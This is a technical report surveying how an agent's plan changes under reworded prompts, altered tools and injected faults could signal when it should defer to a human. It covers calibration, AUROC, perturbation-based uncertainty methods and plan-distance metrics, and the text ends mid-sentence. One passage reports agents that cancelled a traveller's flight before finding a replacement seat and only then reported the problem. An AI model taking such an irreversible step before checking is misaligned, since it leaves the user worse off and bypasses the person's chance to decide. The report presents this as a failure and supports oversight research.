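# Using plan sensitivity to perturbation as a signal that an agent should defer

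## What plan instability and deferral mean

Plan instability is the tendency of an AI agent to change its plan when nothing relevant to its task has changed. Suppose a customer writes "cancel my subscription" to a company's customer-service agent, and the agent proposes to close the account at the end of the month. Another customer in the same position writes "end my plan", and the agent proposes a move to a cheaper tariff. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use this pair of phrases in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and argue that people cannot trust an agent with real customers if it fails on such rewordings. The company can test for instability by rewording the first customer's request itself and running the agent on both versions. If the proposals differ, it can let a person decide what to do.

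An agent, in this sense, is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools (a database search, a refund function) or by acting in some other environment. Its plan is the sequence of actions it proposes or carries out, and a rollout is one complete run of the agent on a task. A perturbation is a deliberate change to the prompt, context, tools or observations that the agent receives. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, write a rollout down as a chain. A task specification $E_0$ fixes what needs doing, and the user puts it into words as an initial query $O_0$. At each turn $i$ the agent draws an action from a probability distribution that depends on everything so far,

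$$A_i \sim P(\cdot \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}),$$

and a tool or the user then returns an observation $O_i$, which joins the record for the next turn. Because the agent draws its actions at random, two rollouts from the same request can part ways at any turn, and from then on the agent is reacting to different observations.

An agent defers when, instead of acting alone, it asks a question, passes the decision to a human or a stronger system, or stops. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for contact between agents and people, lets an agent continue, halt or request a human. The agent requests a human when its confidence in its next action falls below a threshold, when the action is irreversible, or when it is stuck in a loop. The scoring rubric in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) rewards similar behaviour on ambiguous tasks, and gives the most weight to making no irreversible changes until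 the ambiguity is resolved. The right form of deferral depends mostly on who has the missing information. The subscriber can explain in one line what "end my plan" meant. An unusual refund may need a supervisor, and if nobody is available, stopping may be the only safe choice.

Deferral also has to come before the agent acts on its plan. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agents cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then reported the problem to a traveller who now had no flight. The paper does not count this, or silently halting halfway, as abstention, its term for deferral. So a check for plan instability has to compare plans before the agent carries any of them out, or run the agent in a copy of the environment where its actions have no real effects.

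### The argument and where it can fail

The case for treating instability as a reason to defer goes roughly like this:

1. Two prompts ask for the same thing in the same situation, so whatever plan is right for one is right for the other.
2. The agent produces different plans for them.
3. Something other than the task, such as the wording, therefore helped to determine the plan.
4. A plan that rests partly on irrelevant details deserves less trust than one that does not, and below some level of trust the agent should defer.

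If an agent's plans differ between wordings by more than they ordinarily vary from run to run, it follows almost directly that the wording shaped the plan. Concluding that the plan therefore deserves less trust is an empirical bet.

When a perturbation changes an agent's plan, the new plan may be just as good. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has to add input validation to a login form. It might start with the page, the server code, or the tests, and all of these can end in working software. In the extreme case, an agent has two equally good plans, and a stray comma can switch it from one to the other. That switch carries no information about error. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models often match or beat larger ones on consistency across identical runs, and they suggest this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task. If the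 same holds under rewording, a rule that defers at every change of plan would hold back the more capable agents.

Instability can be a reason to doubt a plan, but a deferral rule based on it also fails when the plan is stable and wrong. An agent that has misunderstood the refund policy will probably misunderstand it under every wording of the task and repeat nearly the same wrong actions. Rabanser and colleagues prefer an agent that reliably succeeds on a fixed 60% of tasks to one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task, because the operator can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent. That seems right for an operator with time to study the failures. But for a deferral rule that relies on instability alone, the predictable agent is the worst case, because its plans look stable on all forty of the tasks it fails in every hundred.

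### Random variation, rewording and changes that matter

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) separates two questions about an agent: whether it gets the same outcome when it repeats a task, and how its performance changes under paraphrases, formatting changes or tool failures. Most of the evidence on agents concerns repeated runs, so it bears on plan instability only indirectly.

Repeat-run variation is the difference between rollouts on an identical input. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate it with an airline agent that approves a refund request on three attempts and denies the same request on two. In their experiments, they ran each task five times and, where the model supported it, set the temperature (which controls the randomness in choosing each word) to zero. The runs still differed, which they attributed to causes such as rounding in floating-point arithmetic and the way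 a busy server groups requests together. Any measure of plan instability has to subtract this background variation. If an agent's plans differ in 30% of pairs of identical runs and in 35% of pairs with different wordings, rewording accounts for only about five percentage points.

A meaning-preserving perturbation is a change, such as a paraphrase, that leaves the right plan the same. In the notation of Oh and colleagues, it changes the query $O_0$ but keeps the task $E_0$ fixed, whereas a repeat run keeps both fixed. They point out that most work on uncertainty in language models considers only the spread of answers to a given question and ignores variation in how people ask it. That variation can cause harmful mistakes. In another example from Rabanser and colleagues, an agent correctly books a flight for "Friday morning", but when the request says "Friday AM", it searches the wrong date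 and books the wrong flight.

The study tested five paraphrases of each task and found that sensitivity to rewording varies substantially across its 15 models. It measured this sensitivity as accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, the agent still scores a perfect 1, although twenty outcomes changed. The study compared the agents' action sequences directly, but only across identical prompts. So even though it tests both repetition and rewording, it does not measure plan instability as such.

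Some changes to the input ought to change the plan. *AgentAbstain* consists of 263 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in a pair differ in one detail of the instruction, the tools or the environment. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask in the other. In one task, the agent must prepare a briefing on a policy draft after checking that the approved version dates from 2024. In the version that calls for abstention, the file's metadata gives 2024 but the official registry gives 2025. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that chooses at random between acting and abstaining gets at most 25% right on average. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 models got fewer than half. (Each model ran each task only once, so some of the apparent responses to the altered detail may be variation between runs.) An agent whose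 plan never changed would do very badly on this test because it would be ignoring its input.

The boundary between harmless and relevant changes is not always sharp. In one of the original requests in Rabanser and colleagues' work, a traveller "would like to depart after 11 AM". A stronger paraphrase reads "nothing before 11 AM please", which turns a preference into something more like a condition. If the only cheap flight leaves at 10:40, an agent could reasonably offer it in reply to the original and withhold it in reply to the paraphrase.

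### Calibration and discrimination

The obvious alternative to measuring plan instability is to ask the agent how confident it is. Whether that works depends on the answer's calibration and discrimination, which are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities of success match actual success rates. Discrimination is how well a score ranks successes above failures. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

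An agent that states 80% confidence on each of 100 tasks and succeeds on 80 of them is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison between a success and a failure is a tie. If a human takes over 20 of the tasks, the scores can't be used to choose which ones, so the human gets, on average, 16 tasks that the agent would have done correctly and 4 that it would have failed. The agent keeps the other 80 tasks and fails an average of 16, so its success rate on them is still 80%.

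Another agent might estimate a 60% chance of success on each of the 80 tasks it completes successfully and 50% on each of the 20 it fails. These estimates are badly calibrated, since the tasks marked 60% always succeed and those marked 50% never do, but their AUROC is 1. If the agent defers whenever its estimate is 50%, the human gets exactly the 20 tasks it would have failed. The agent handles the other 80 without error, so its task coverage (the share of tasks it handles itself) is 80%.

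Choosing which tasks to defer therefore depends on discrimination. Calibration matters when somebody has to set a threshold as a probability. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a team that automatically blocks code changes whenever a reviewing agent reports more than 85% confidence that it has found a bug. The warnings the agent gives with 90% confidence are right 55% of the time, and the team ends up blocking dozens of legitimate changes.

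Plan instability must first discriminate between tasks, meaning that the agent should fail more often on tasks where its plan changes. If it does, evaluators can then estimate the probability of failure at each level of instability by counting how often the agent succeeded there. The raw score is not itself a probability, so an agent that changes its plan on three of five paraphrases does not necessarily have a 60% chance of failing.

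Existing confidence signals are imperfect, so another one could help. Oh and colleagues tested three of them with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on a customer-service benchmark and got AUROC values from 0.47 to 0.69. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. They also found that discrimination improved on their customer-service tasks but hardly at all on a benchmark of general research questions, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

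### Deep uncertainty

These success rates can be measured only if someone can count successes on enough similar tasks and people agree on what a success is. A company can do this with ten thousand graded refund requests, but not when it has just given its agent a new kind of task. Users may also disagree about which result they wanted.

Policy analysts faced the same difficulty long before AI agents existed, and they call it deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines it as a situation where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that describes how the important factors interact, the probabilities of the uncertain quantities, or the value of the possible outcomes. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) call these gaps model, parameter and objective uncertainty.

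The methods for dealing with it grew out of an argument at RAND, an American policy research organisation, in the early 1980s. RAND had invested heavily in computer simulations of combat. When a British task force set sail for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to use the two months of the voyage to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant to give insight. This raised the awkward question of what a model is good for if nobody believes its forecasts.

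Lempert and colleagues chose to run the model over hundreds to millions of scenarios and look for plans that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives in most of them. They argued that a policy carefully fitted to a best-guess forecast may fail as soon as events depart from it. Most forecasts of Channel Tunnel traffic, for example, left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by the ferries, and twenty years after the opening in 1994 the tunnel still had fewer passengers than planned. In conventional decision analysis, people first agree on the probabilities and then rank the options. Scenario testing instead starts from a proposed plan and searches for the futures in which it fails, and people who disagree about how likely those futures are can still look at the same list. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water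 supply, energy and coastal protection among the method's current uses.

The idea applies only partly to agents. A policy analyst tests a fixed plan in different situations, while someone who rewords a prompt keeps the situation fixed and checks whether the plan changes. Unlike rewording, scenario testing offers a way to tell whether two different plans are equally good. Suppose the customer-service agent wavers between closing an account today and closing it at the end of the month. If customers come out equally well in every situation the company can think of (a prepaid year, a shared family account, an unpaid invoice), the wavering is harmless. If closing today wipes out what a customer has already paid for, the agent should ask before acting. Comparing the plans across many scenarios requires a robustness metric, a rule that reduces a plan's performance across all of them to one number.

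## Choosing what to change in the prompt and context

Testing whether a plan is unstable starts with finding perturbations that should leave the right plan unchanged. The table lists eight kinds of change, mostly as they would apply to a customer-service agent, but some of them don't meet this condition. The renamed field comes from Rabanser and colleagues.

| Change | Example | Should the right plan stay the same? |
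|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Cancel my subscription" becomes "please stop my subscription" | Yes, if the new wording keeps every condition and leaves open whatever the original left open |
| Reordered details | The account number comes before the complaint instead of after it | Yes, unless the order is itself an instruction ("refund me first, then close the account") |
| Altered system message | "You are a helpful support agent" becomes "You are a friendly support agent" | Yes for a change of tone, no if the edit touches a rule or a permission |
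| Removed examples | The prompt contains two worked refunds instead of three | Yes, if the written policy still covers the case |
| Irrelevant added text | The customer adds a remark about the weather | Yes |
| Renamed tool fields | `flight_number` becomes `flightNumber` | Yes, because the tool still does the same thing |
| Injected tool faults | The refund tool times out | The goal stays the same, but the agent should retry or find another route |
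| Noisy or missing observations | The account record arrives without its renewal date | Often not: the agent may need to look the date up or ask |

A simple way to check an edited system message or a removed example is to give a colleague only the remaining text and ask what the agent should do. If the colleague can't tell, the change removed something that mattered.

Evaluators should score faults and missing data separately from paraphrases. When the refund tool times out, a good agent tries again or opens a ticket, and a naive comparison of action sequences would count that as instability. If a tool fails often, the best plan may be different from the start. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng et al., 2025) gives the example of an investor choosing between a stock with a certain profit of 0.9 and one that earns 1 with a probability of 60% and otherwise nothing. The second stock would be the better choice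 if it always paid, but on average it earns only 0.6. In the paper's block-stacking task, the performance of several planning methods dropped sharply when actions were made to fail 20% of the time. When testing with faults, evaluators should therefore put much more weight on whether the agent still reached the goal safely than on whether it took the same steps.

Irrelevant text is a cleaner test, though a small amount may not reveal much about an agent. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) appended single words such as "banana" or "kindly" to 900 questions. Five of the seven models were most accurate on the unaltered questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 59% to 46% when the added word was random. But these models had to answer in a single token (a word or piece of a word). When they could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically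 significant. An agent usually writes out some reasoning before it acts, so it is closer to the free-answer case. A paragraph of plausible but irrelevant account history would probably be a harder test for it than a single added word.

### Checking that a paraphrase kept its meaning

Paraphrases are the most useful perturbation and the easiest to get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues told GPT-4o to preserve all the original information when writing theirs, then filtered out formatting errors and anything under ten characters. Some of their published examples still lose or add information. One changes "3 checked bags" to "a few bags with me---three total", which no longer mentions checking them in and could change the price. Another task asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase names France and Paris, which saves the agent two steps,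 so a shorter plan is the right response.

A partly automatic check uses a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The check has to run in both directions. "Refund my order" follows from "refund my order and close my account", but not the reverse, so a one-way check could miss the dropped request. The more common alternative is to turn both texts into vectors (embeddings) and measure how close they are. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, found that inference-based comparisons of answers generally beat embedding-based ones at telling right answers from wrong ones. They suggest this is because two texts can be close as vectors and still conflict on a date or a name. That would also be a problem when checking paraphrases of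 a booking request. A short script can compare names, dates, amounts and limits directly, and a person should read at least a sample of the paraphrases that pass.

These checks can miss a problem with ambiguous requests. Suppose a customer writes "end my plan", which could mean closing the account or leaving the current tariff. A language model asked for five paraphrases may read this as a request to close the account and write five versions of "cancel my subscription". The agent then produces the same plan five times, without the variation that should have made it ask what the customer meant.

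*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) measured this effect. Its method for detecting ambiguous questions reached an AUROC of 0.708 when the questions were reworded by a fixed rule too crude to interpret them. When a language model paraphrased the questions freely, the AUROC fell to 0.637, and the measured uncertainty dropped below that of a baseline with no rewording. For short or vague requests, it therefore seems safer to use mechanical changes, such as reordering, or to have a person confirm that each paraphrase still allows every reading of the original.

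### Three methods from question answering

Methods that measure uncertainty by altering the prompt were developed mostly on single questions, without tools or a sequence of actions. Three papers from 2024 and 2025 set out the main versions, using models that are now old.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, were concerned with questions on which a model is confidently wrong. GPT-3, for example, gave a 92% probability to "no" when they asked whether Jay-Z will reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar. (He will.) Asking the same question again mostly produces the same answer, so repetition makes the model look reliable. Their method, whose name stands for "sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification", works as follows:

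1. Start with the original prompt $x_0$ and make $k$ altered versions $x_1, \dots, x_k$. These can be paraphrases from ChatGPT, copies with meaningless additions such as extra line breaks, or copies with a different system message. The temperature can change as well.
2. Run the model once on each prompt, including the original, and collect the answers $y_0, \dots, y_k$.
3. Compare the original answer with each of the others and take a weighted average of the similarities:

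$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}, \qquad w_i = s(x_0, x_i).$$

For yes-or-no questions, the similarity $s(y_0, y_i)$ is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. For longer answers, a measure of shared word sequences worked best. The weights $w_i$ give less influence to altered prompts that differ greatly from the original, which limits the damage from a bad paraphrase. In the Jay-Z example, two of the four paraphrases produced "yes" and two produced "no", so the confidence in the original "no" was 0.5. Gao and colleagues also tried averaging the model's own confidence across the prompts, and neither approach was better in every case.

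Across five models and four question-answering datasets, SPUQ cut expected calibration error by 50% on average compared with earlier methods. This metric sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The benefit levelled off at about five altered prompts, and paraphrasing gave the best calibration in more than half of the tests.

SPUQ can change the wording and the temperature together, and it takes only one answer per prompt. This is awkward for measuring plan instability because nobody can tell which change caused a disagreement. Raising the temperature makes almost any model's answers disagree more. That lowers confidence, which improves the calibration of an overconfident model even if it does little to identify the wrong answers.

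In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) later tested these changes separately on GPT-3.5. The gains from changing the temperature came with a loss of accuracy, while those from paraphrasing did not. They call their measure calibration, but it is AUROC, which measures discrimination as this report uses the term. On a set of trivia questions, they also divided twelve answers per question among different numbers of wordings. One wording with twelve answers gave an AUROC of 0.835, four wordings with three answers each gave 0.874, and six wordings with two answers each gave 0.864. On a second dataset, six wordings did better than four.

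Cox and colleagues then split the spread of answers into differences between wordings and differences within a wording, a separation that measuring plan instability also requires. Chance alone makes the averages for different wordings differ, so they estimate that, with three answers per wording, a model unaffected by wording would still have about 33% of its spread between wordings. On the trivia questions, the chat version of Llama 2 had 46% and the base version, which was not trained as an assistant, had 44%. Paraphrasing also improved discrimination much more in the chat version. Since most agents run on models with that sort of further training, this is mildly encouraging for using rewording as a signal.

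Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, offer a reason to expect the share of matching answers to behave like a probability. Take a multiple-choice question with two plausible answers, A and B, and a model that always outputs the one it rates as likelier. Inside the model, the question becomes a vector $z$, and the model outputs A whenever $w^\top z$ is positive, where $w$ marks the boundary between the two answers. Rephrasing the question moves the vector slightly, from an average position $z_{\text{mean}}$ to $z_{\text{mean}} + \epsilon$. If the movement across the boundary, $w^\top \epsilon$, follows a standard logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one), the share of rephrasings that produce A is

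$$p_A = P\left(w^\top \epsilon > -w^\top z_{\text{mean}}\right) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w^\top z_{\text{mean}}}}.$$

The right-hand side is also the probability that the model assigns to A at the average phrasing. So a user with no access to the model's internals could recover that probability by rephrasing the question many times and counting how often the model chooses A.

This depends on rephrasing moving the vector by the amount the formula assumes. If it moves the vector more, the count comes out closer to 50–50 than the model's own probability. Yang and colleagues found that the distribution was often close to logistic. But the recovered probability is calibrated only if the model's own probability was, which the proof doesn't establish.

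The experiments used three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, three sets of multiple-choice questions and ten rephrasings per question. The four styles of rephrasing ranged from swapping synonyms to "expansion", which makes the question longer and more detailed. With expansion, Mistral-7B's calibration error on the harder of two science sets fell from 0.258 to 0.133, and its AUROC rose from 0.5 to 0.847. The baseline treated every answer as certain, so its AUROC had to be 0.5.

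Accuracy also fell, from 74% to 60%, so the Brier score, a squared error that penalises both wrong answers and badly judged confidence, hardly improved (0.517 to 0.509). Yang and colleagues suspect that some rephrasings destroyed the meaning of the question. In one of their examples, the original question is which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the right option is saliva. The expanded version adds "through enzyme secretion", which could point towards two wrong options that begin with "enzymes". An operator can avoid most of the loss of accuracy by acting only on the plan from the original prompt and using the altered prompts just to measure agreement.

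Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, add a more general argument, repeated runs for each paraphrase, and a different score. The argument is easiest to picture as a map with contour lines. The right answer $f^\star$ stays constant along a contour, as it does across paraphrases, so the output of a good model $\hat f$ should stay constant there too. For small random steps of size $\sigma$ along the contour, they prove that

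$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} \operatorname{Var}[\hat f(x')] \approx \lVert \nabla \hat f(x_0) \rVert^2 \sin^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the direction in which the model's output changes fastest and the direction in which the right answer does. More variation means that the model is responding to the wrong things. Zero variation doesn't make it right, however. A model that always outputs the correct value plus ten has $\theta = 0$, never wavers across paraphrases, and is wrong every time.

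The score itself works backwards, from answers to questions. It compares every pair of paraphrases and every pair of answers, and scales each table of similarities so that its rows add up to 1. Multiplying the two tables, $P_y P_x$, gives each answer a probability distribution over the questions that might have produced it. If $p_i$ is the probability that answer $i$ gives to the question it actually came from, the score is

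$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{n} p_i \log p_i,$$

and Song and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign that similar questions led to different answers or the other way round. One consequence of the formula is that the paraphrases have to differ somewhat. If the similarity measure rated them all as identical, every probability would be $1/(n+1)$ and the score would be the same whatever the answers were.

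That may partly explain why a more aggressive way of altering prompts gave better results than ChatGPT's paraphrases. This method replaces keywords with synonyms, broader terms or narrower terms, or deletes them, and recombines the resulting sentences. It is risky for an agent because it can change the task, for example by replacing "refund" with the broader term "payment".

The repeated runs are the more useful addition because they help separate the effect of wording from random variation. With GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice exam questions, the method's AUROC was 0.780 with repeats and 0.604 without them. On trivia questions, it was 0.788 with repeats and 0.743 without, a difference within the margin of error. After Song and colleagues rescaled the scores into probabilities, Inv-Entropy had the best or second-best Brier score on all five datasets.

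In later comparisons, these methods performed reasonably well but did not stand out. Wang and Zhang compared 24 ways of estimating uncertainty on newer models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and gave the perturbation methods the original question plus four rewrites. No method was best throughout. SPUQ's AUROC was competitive but not among the highest. Inv-Entropy ranked answers less well and did comparatively better on calibration error and Brier score, but ranking matters more for deciding which tasks to defer.

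*Conformal prediction* outputs a set of candidate answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one at a chosen average rate. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that even with this guarantee, two people who ask the same thing in different words can get different sets.

### Perturbing agents

Rabanser and colleagues applied perturbations to agents, running their 15 models on two benchmarks. In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The study used 26 airline tasks from it that had passed a check for errors. GAIA consists of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning.

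The five paraphrases of each task imitated the way people type, with typos, abbreviations and fragments such as "latest census pls". On τ-bench, the researchers can also instruct the simulated customer to keep the new style in later messages. This is closer to real use than rewording only the opening request, but it also changes the agent's observations as the conversation goes on.

A separate test changed the tools by renaming fields, rewriting "14:00:00" as "2:00 PM" and wrapping responses in an extra layer of structure. The software translated the agent's calls back before running them, so the database behaved as before.

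In the fault test, each tool call had a 0.2 probability of a fault. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults, server errors 25%, rate limits 20% and network errors 15%, and the rest were incomplete, garbled or empty responses. In the published pseudocode, the code around the tool tries to recover up to three times before it returns an error, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent therefore sees a lasting fault in only $0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$ of its calls, or about one in fifty.

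Most models scored near the maximum both in tests with faults and in tests with altered tools. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their tests left out many real disruptions, such as a new version of a company's API. Sensitivity to paraphrases, by contrast, varied widely between models. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy when the wording changed, but on GAIA several lost a lot. The researchers argue that a customer-service request allows only a few valid sequences of tool calls, whereas a slightly different reading of an open research question can send an agent on a different search.

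That claim is about plans and would be consistent with greater plan instability on GAIA, but the robustness scores measure only lost accuracy. An agent could follow a different plan for every paraphrase and still get a perfect score if it always reached the right answer.

### Picking a small set

Every perturbation requires at least one extra run of the agent, so an operator needs to be selective. It helps to separate changes worth testing on each request from those worth testing only before a release. Customers' wording and the amount of irrelevant detail they include vary between requests, so these are worth testing each time. Tool fields, system messages and worked examples usually change only when the company updates its software. Testing a renamed field once before an update could prevent an outage, but repeating the test on every refund request would waste money.

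The company's own message logs are probably the best source of rewordings, because requests that led to the same correct action show how customers differ in asking for it. If most customers dictate their messages, the test set should include transcription errors. If they fill in a form with fixed fields, paraphrasing will add little, and long or irrelevant notes in the comment box are a better test. Each version should change only one thing, since otherwise it will be unclear which change altered the plan.

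The subscription company could start with the original request, two rewordings based on its logs, and one version with an unrelated complaint at the end. Three dry runs of each version make twelve in total, the same split that worked best for Cox and colleagues on trivia questions. The company would have to test whether it suits agents by trying the set on past tasks with known results. A perturbation that never changes the plan wastes runs, and one that changes it as often on successful tasks as on failed ones would send good work to a human for no reason.

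An automated search can find wordings that break the agent, but those no customer would write are more useful for finding its weak points before release than for checking each request. A record with a missing renewal date also belongs in the pre-release tests, where the agent passes if it changes its plan and asks for the date.

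## Measuring how much the plan changed

Once the subscription company has run its agent three times on each of four versions of a request, it has twelve plans to compare. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, separates three parts of a run that can vary independently: the tools the agent calls and their order, the arguments it passes to them (such as an account number or a refund amount), and the text of its final reply. The useful measures compare the tool calls and arguments rather than the replies. Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or searching email, with identical prompts. Fewer than 5% of the final replies matched exactly, even when the agent had called the same tools in the same order.

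### Comparing action sequences

The simplest measure is the number of different action sequences the agent produces. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching documents. With identical prompts, the models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences per question. The count is easy to explain, but it treats a small difference between two plans the same as a large one. On a task with thirty steps, nearly every run may be unique, and then the count carries no information.

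Mehta also records the first step at which the runs diverge. In Yagubyan's data, 60% of first divergences came within the first two steps, so comparing only those steps would catch many differences with little computation.

Normalised edit distance measures the size of the difference. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence $\pi$ into another sequence $\pi'$, divided by the length of the longer one:

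$$d_{\text{edit}}(\pi, \pi') = \frac{\operatorname{Lev}(\pi, \pi')}{\max(|\pi|, |\pi'|)}.$$

The result is 0 for identical plans and at most 1. Rabanser and colleagues average it over all pairs of runs on the same prompt. Yagubyan does the same with tool names and subtracts the average from 1 to get a similarity score.

Jensen–Shannon divergence ignores order and compares how often each plan uses each action. If $p(a)$ and $q(a)$ are the shares of action $a$ in the two plans, and $m$ is the average of $p$ and $q$, then

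$$\operatorname{JSD}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{p(a)}{m(a)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_a q(a)\log_2\frac{q(a)}{m(a)}.$$

The divergence also runs from 0 to 1. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) use it alongside a cruder measure of agreement on tools, which divides the number of different tools that both plans use by the number that either plan uses. The divergence usually detects a mistake such as issuing the same refund twice, which the cruder measure misses because the set of tools doesn't change.

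None of these measures notices a wrong amount if it looks only at tool names. To compare arguments, Yagubyan lists the name–value pairs in each call, $f$ and $f'$, and computes

$$\frac{|f \cap f'|}{|f \cup f'|}$$

for each step that both runs reach, then averages over steps and pairs of runs. Suppose one run refunds 20 dollars to account 118 and another refunds 200 dollars to the same account. The two calls have one pair in common out of three distinct pairs, so their agreement is 0.33. Across all tasks, the average was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Many of the differences in arguments were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capital letters. But exact matching penalises a capital letter as much as an extra zero on a refund. It also compares step 2 with step 2 and step 3 with step 3, so one additional lookup near the start can put the rest of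 the plan out of line.

### Plan stability in classical planning

Planning researchers measured the distance between plans long before language models could call tools. In classical planning, a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a fully described starting state to a goal. If something changes, such as a delivery truck breaking down, the program needs a new plan. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) argued in *Plan stability* that the new plan should stay close to the original. According to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), they took the word "stability" by analogy from control theory.

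Their distance is the number of actions that appear in only one of the two plans. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, write it in terms of sets:

$$D(\Pi, \Pi') = |\Pi \setminus \Pi'| + |\Pi' \setminus \Pi|.$$

A small distance between the old and new plans saves work for everyone who relied on the old one. Other agents may need to hear about the changes, a supervisor may want an explanation, and somebody may have to check that the new plan works. Talamadupula and colleagues also found that keeping the old actions is a poor substitute for keeping the commitments that others depend on. If a company has promised a refund by Friday, a new plan could keep every action but break the promise by scheduling the refund for the following Monday.

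In one set of experiments by Fox and colleagues, adapting the old plan changed 8.9% of its first-step actions, while planning again from scratch changed 66.0% (reported in Tewari 2026, *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*). An agent that receives a reworded request in a fresh run also plans from scratch, without referring to its first plan, so the two plans may differ greatly even if both are sound.

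Fox and colleagues, however, were concerned with situations that had changed, where some change of plan was necessary. A rewording test changes only the wording, so the original plan is still available and just as good.

Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, objected that counting actions treats two plans as identical if they contain the same actions in a different order. Their alternative finds the longest sequence of actions that occurs in the same order in both plans, though not necessarily without gaps. It then counts the actions left over and divides by the combined length of the plans to get $\hat{D}_p$. They combine this with $\hat{D}_s$, the share of facts about the world that would differ after the plans finish:

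$$\text{proximity} = 1 - \alpha \hat{D}_p - (1-\alpha)\hat{D}_s.$$

The balance $\alpha$ is 0.5 by default, but Patrón and Birch expect it to depend on the setting.

### A missing check and a harmless swap

Suppose a customer asks for a refund and the agent produces these plans under three wordings of the request:

1. Look up the order, check the refund policy, issue the refund.
2. Look up the order, issue the refund.
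3. Check the refund policy, look up the order, issue the refund.

Plan 3 is as good as plan 1, provided the agent can read the policy before it sees the order. In plan 2, the agent pays out money without checking whether the customer is entitled to it. A useful measure should put plan 2 further from plan 1 than plan 3 is.

| Distance from plan 1 | Plan 2 (missing check) | Plan 3 (swapped steps) |
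|---|---|---|
| Normalised edit distance | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.19 | 0 |
| Fox and colleagues' count of differing actions | 1 | 0 |
| Patrón and Birch's ordered difference, $\hat{D}_p$ | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Edit distance gets the ranking wrong because deleting the check takes one edit and swapping two steps takes two. Patrón and Birch's ordered difference has the same problem. The divergence ranks the two changes correctly. In plan 1, each action makes up a third of the steps. In plan 2, the lookup and the refund each make up half and the check is missing, which gives a divergence of 0.19. Plan 3 has the same action frequencies as plan 1, so its divergence is 0.

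But a divergence of 0 is right here only because the sequence of actions doesn't matter in this case. If the agent issued the refund before looking up the order and checking the policy, the divergence and the count of differing actions would both still be 0.

Another approach is to compare results. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) requires reworded tasks to reach equivalent end states, such as a confirmed reservation in the right passenger's name, regardless of the steps the agent took. Bouchard and Chauhan use a separate language model to judge whether two transcripts reached the same outcome. Either method would rightly ignore the swapped steps, but could also overlook the missing check when the customer turned out to be entitled to the refund, because the account ends up the same.

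Differences between plans therefore need to be weighted by their consequences. Rabanser and colleagues do something similar for rule violations, giving low, medium and high severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 and scoring each task by its worst violation. The company could apply the same scale to differences between plans, with 0 for swapping two lookups, 0.25 for an unnecessary lookup, and 1 for a skipped policy check or a different refund amount. Using the worst difference seems better than averaging, because one skipped check would barely affect the average over a forty-step plan. Someone who knows the refund process has to choose the weights.

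The dependencies between actions could supply some of them. Tewari represents a plan as a graph with an arrow from each action to every action that relies on its results. When an action fails, the damage consists of that action and everything downstream of it. If a plan has $n$ actions and $R$ pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or indirectly, then a failure at a random action affects

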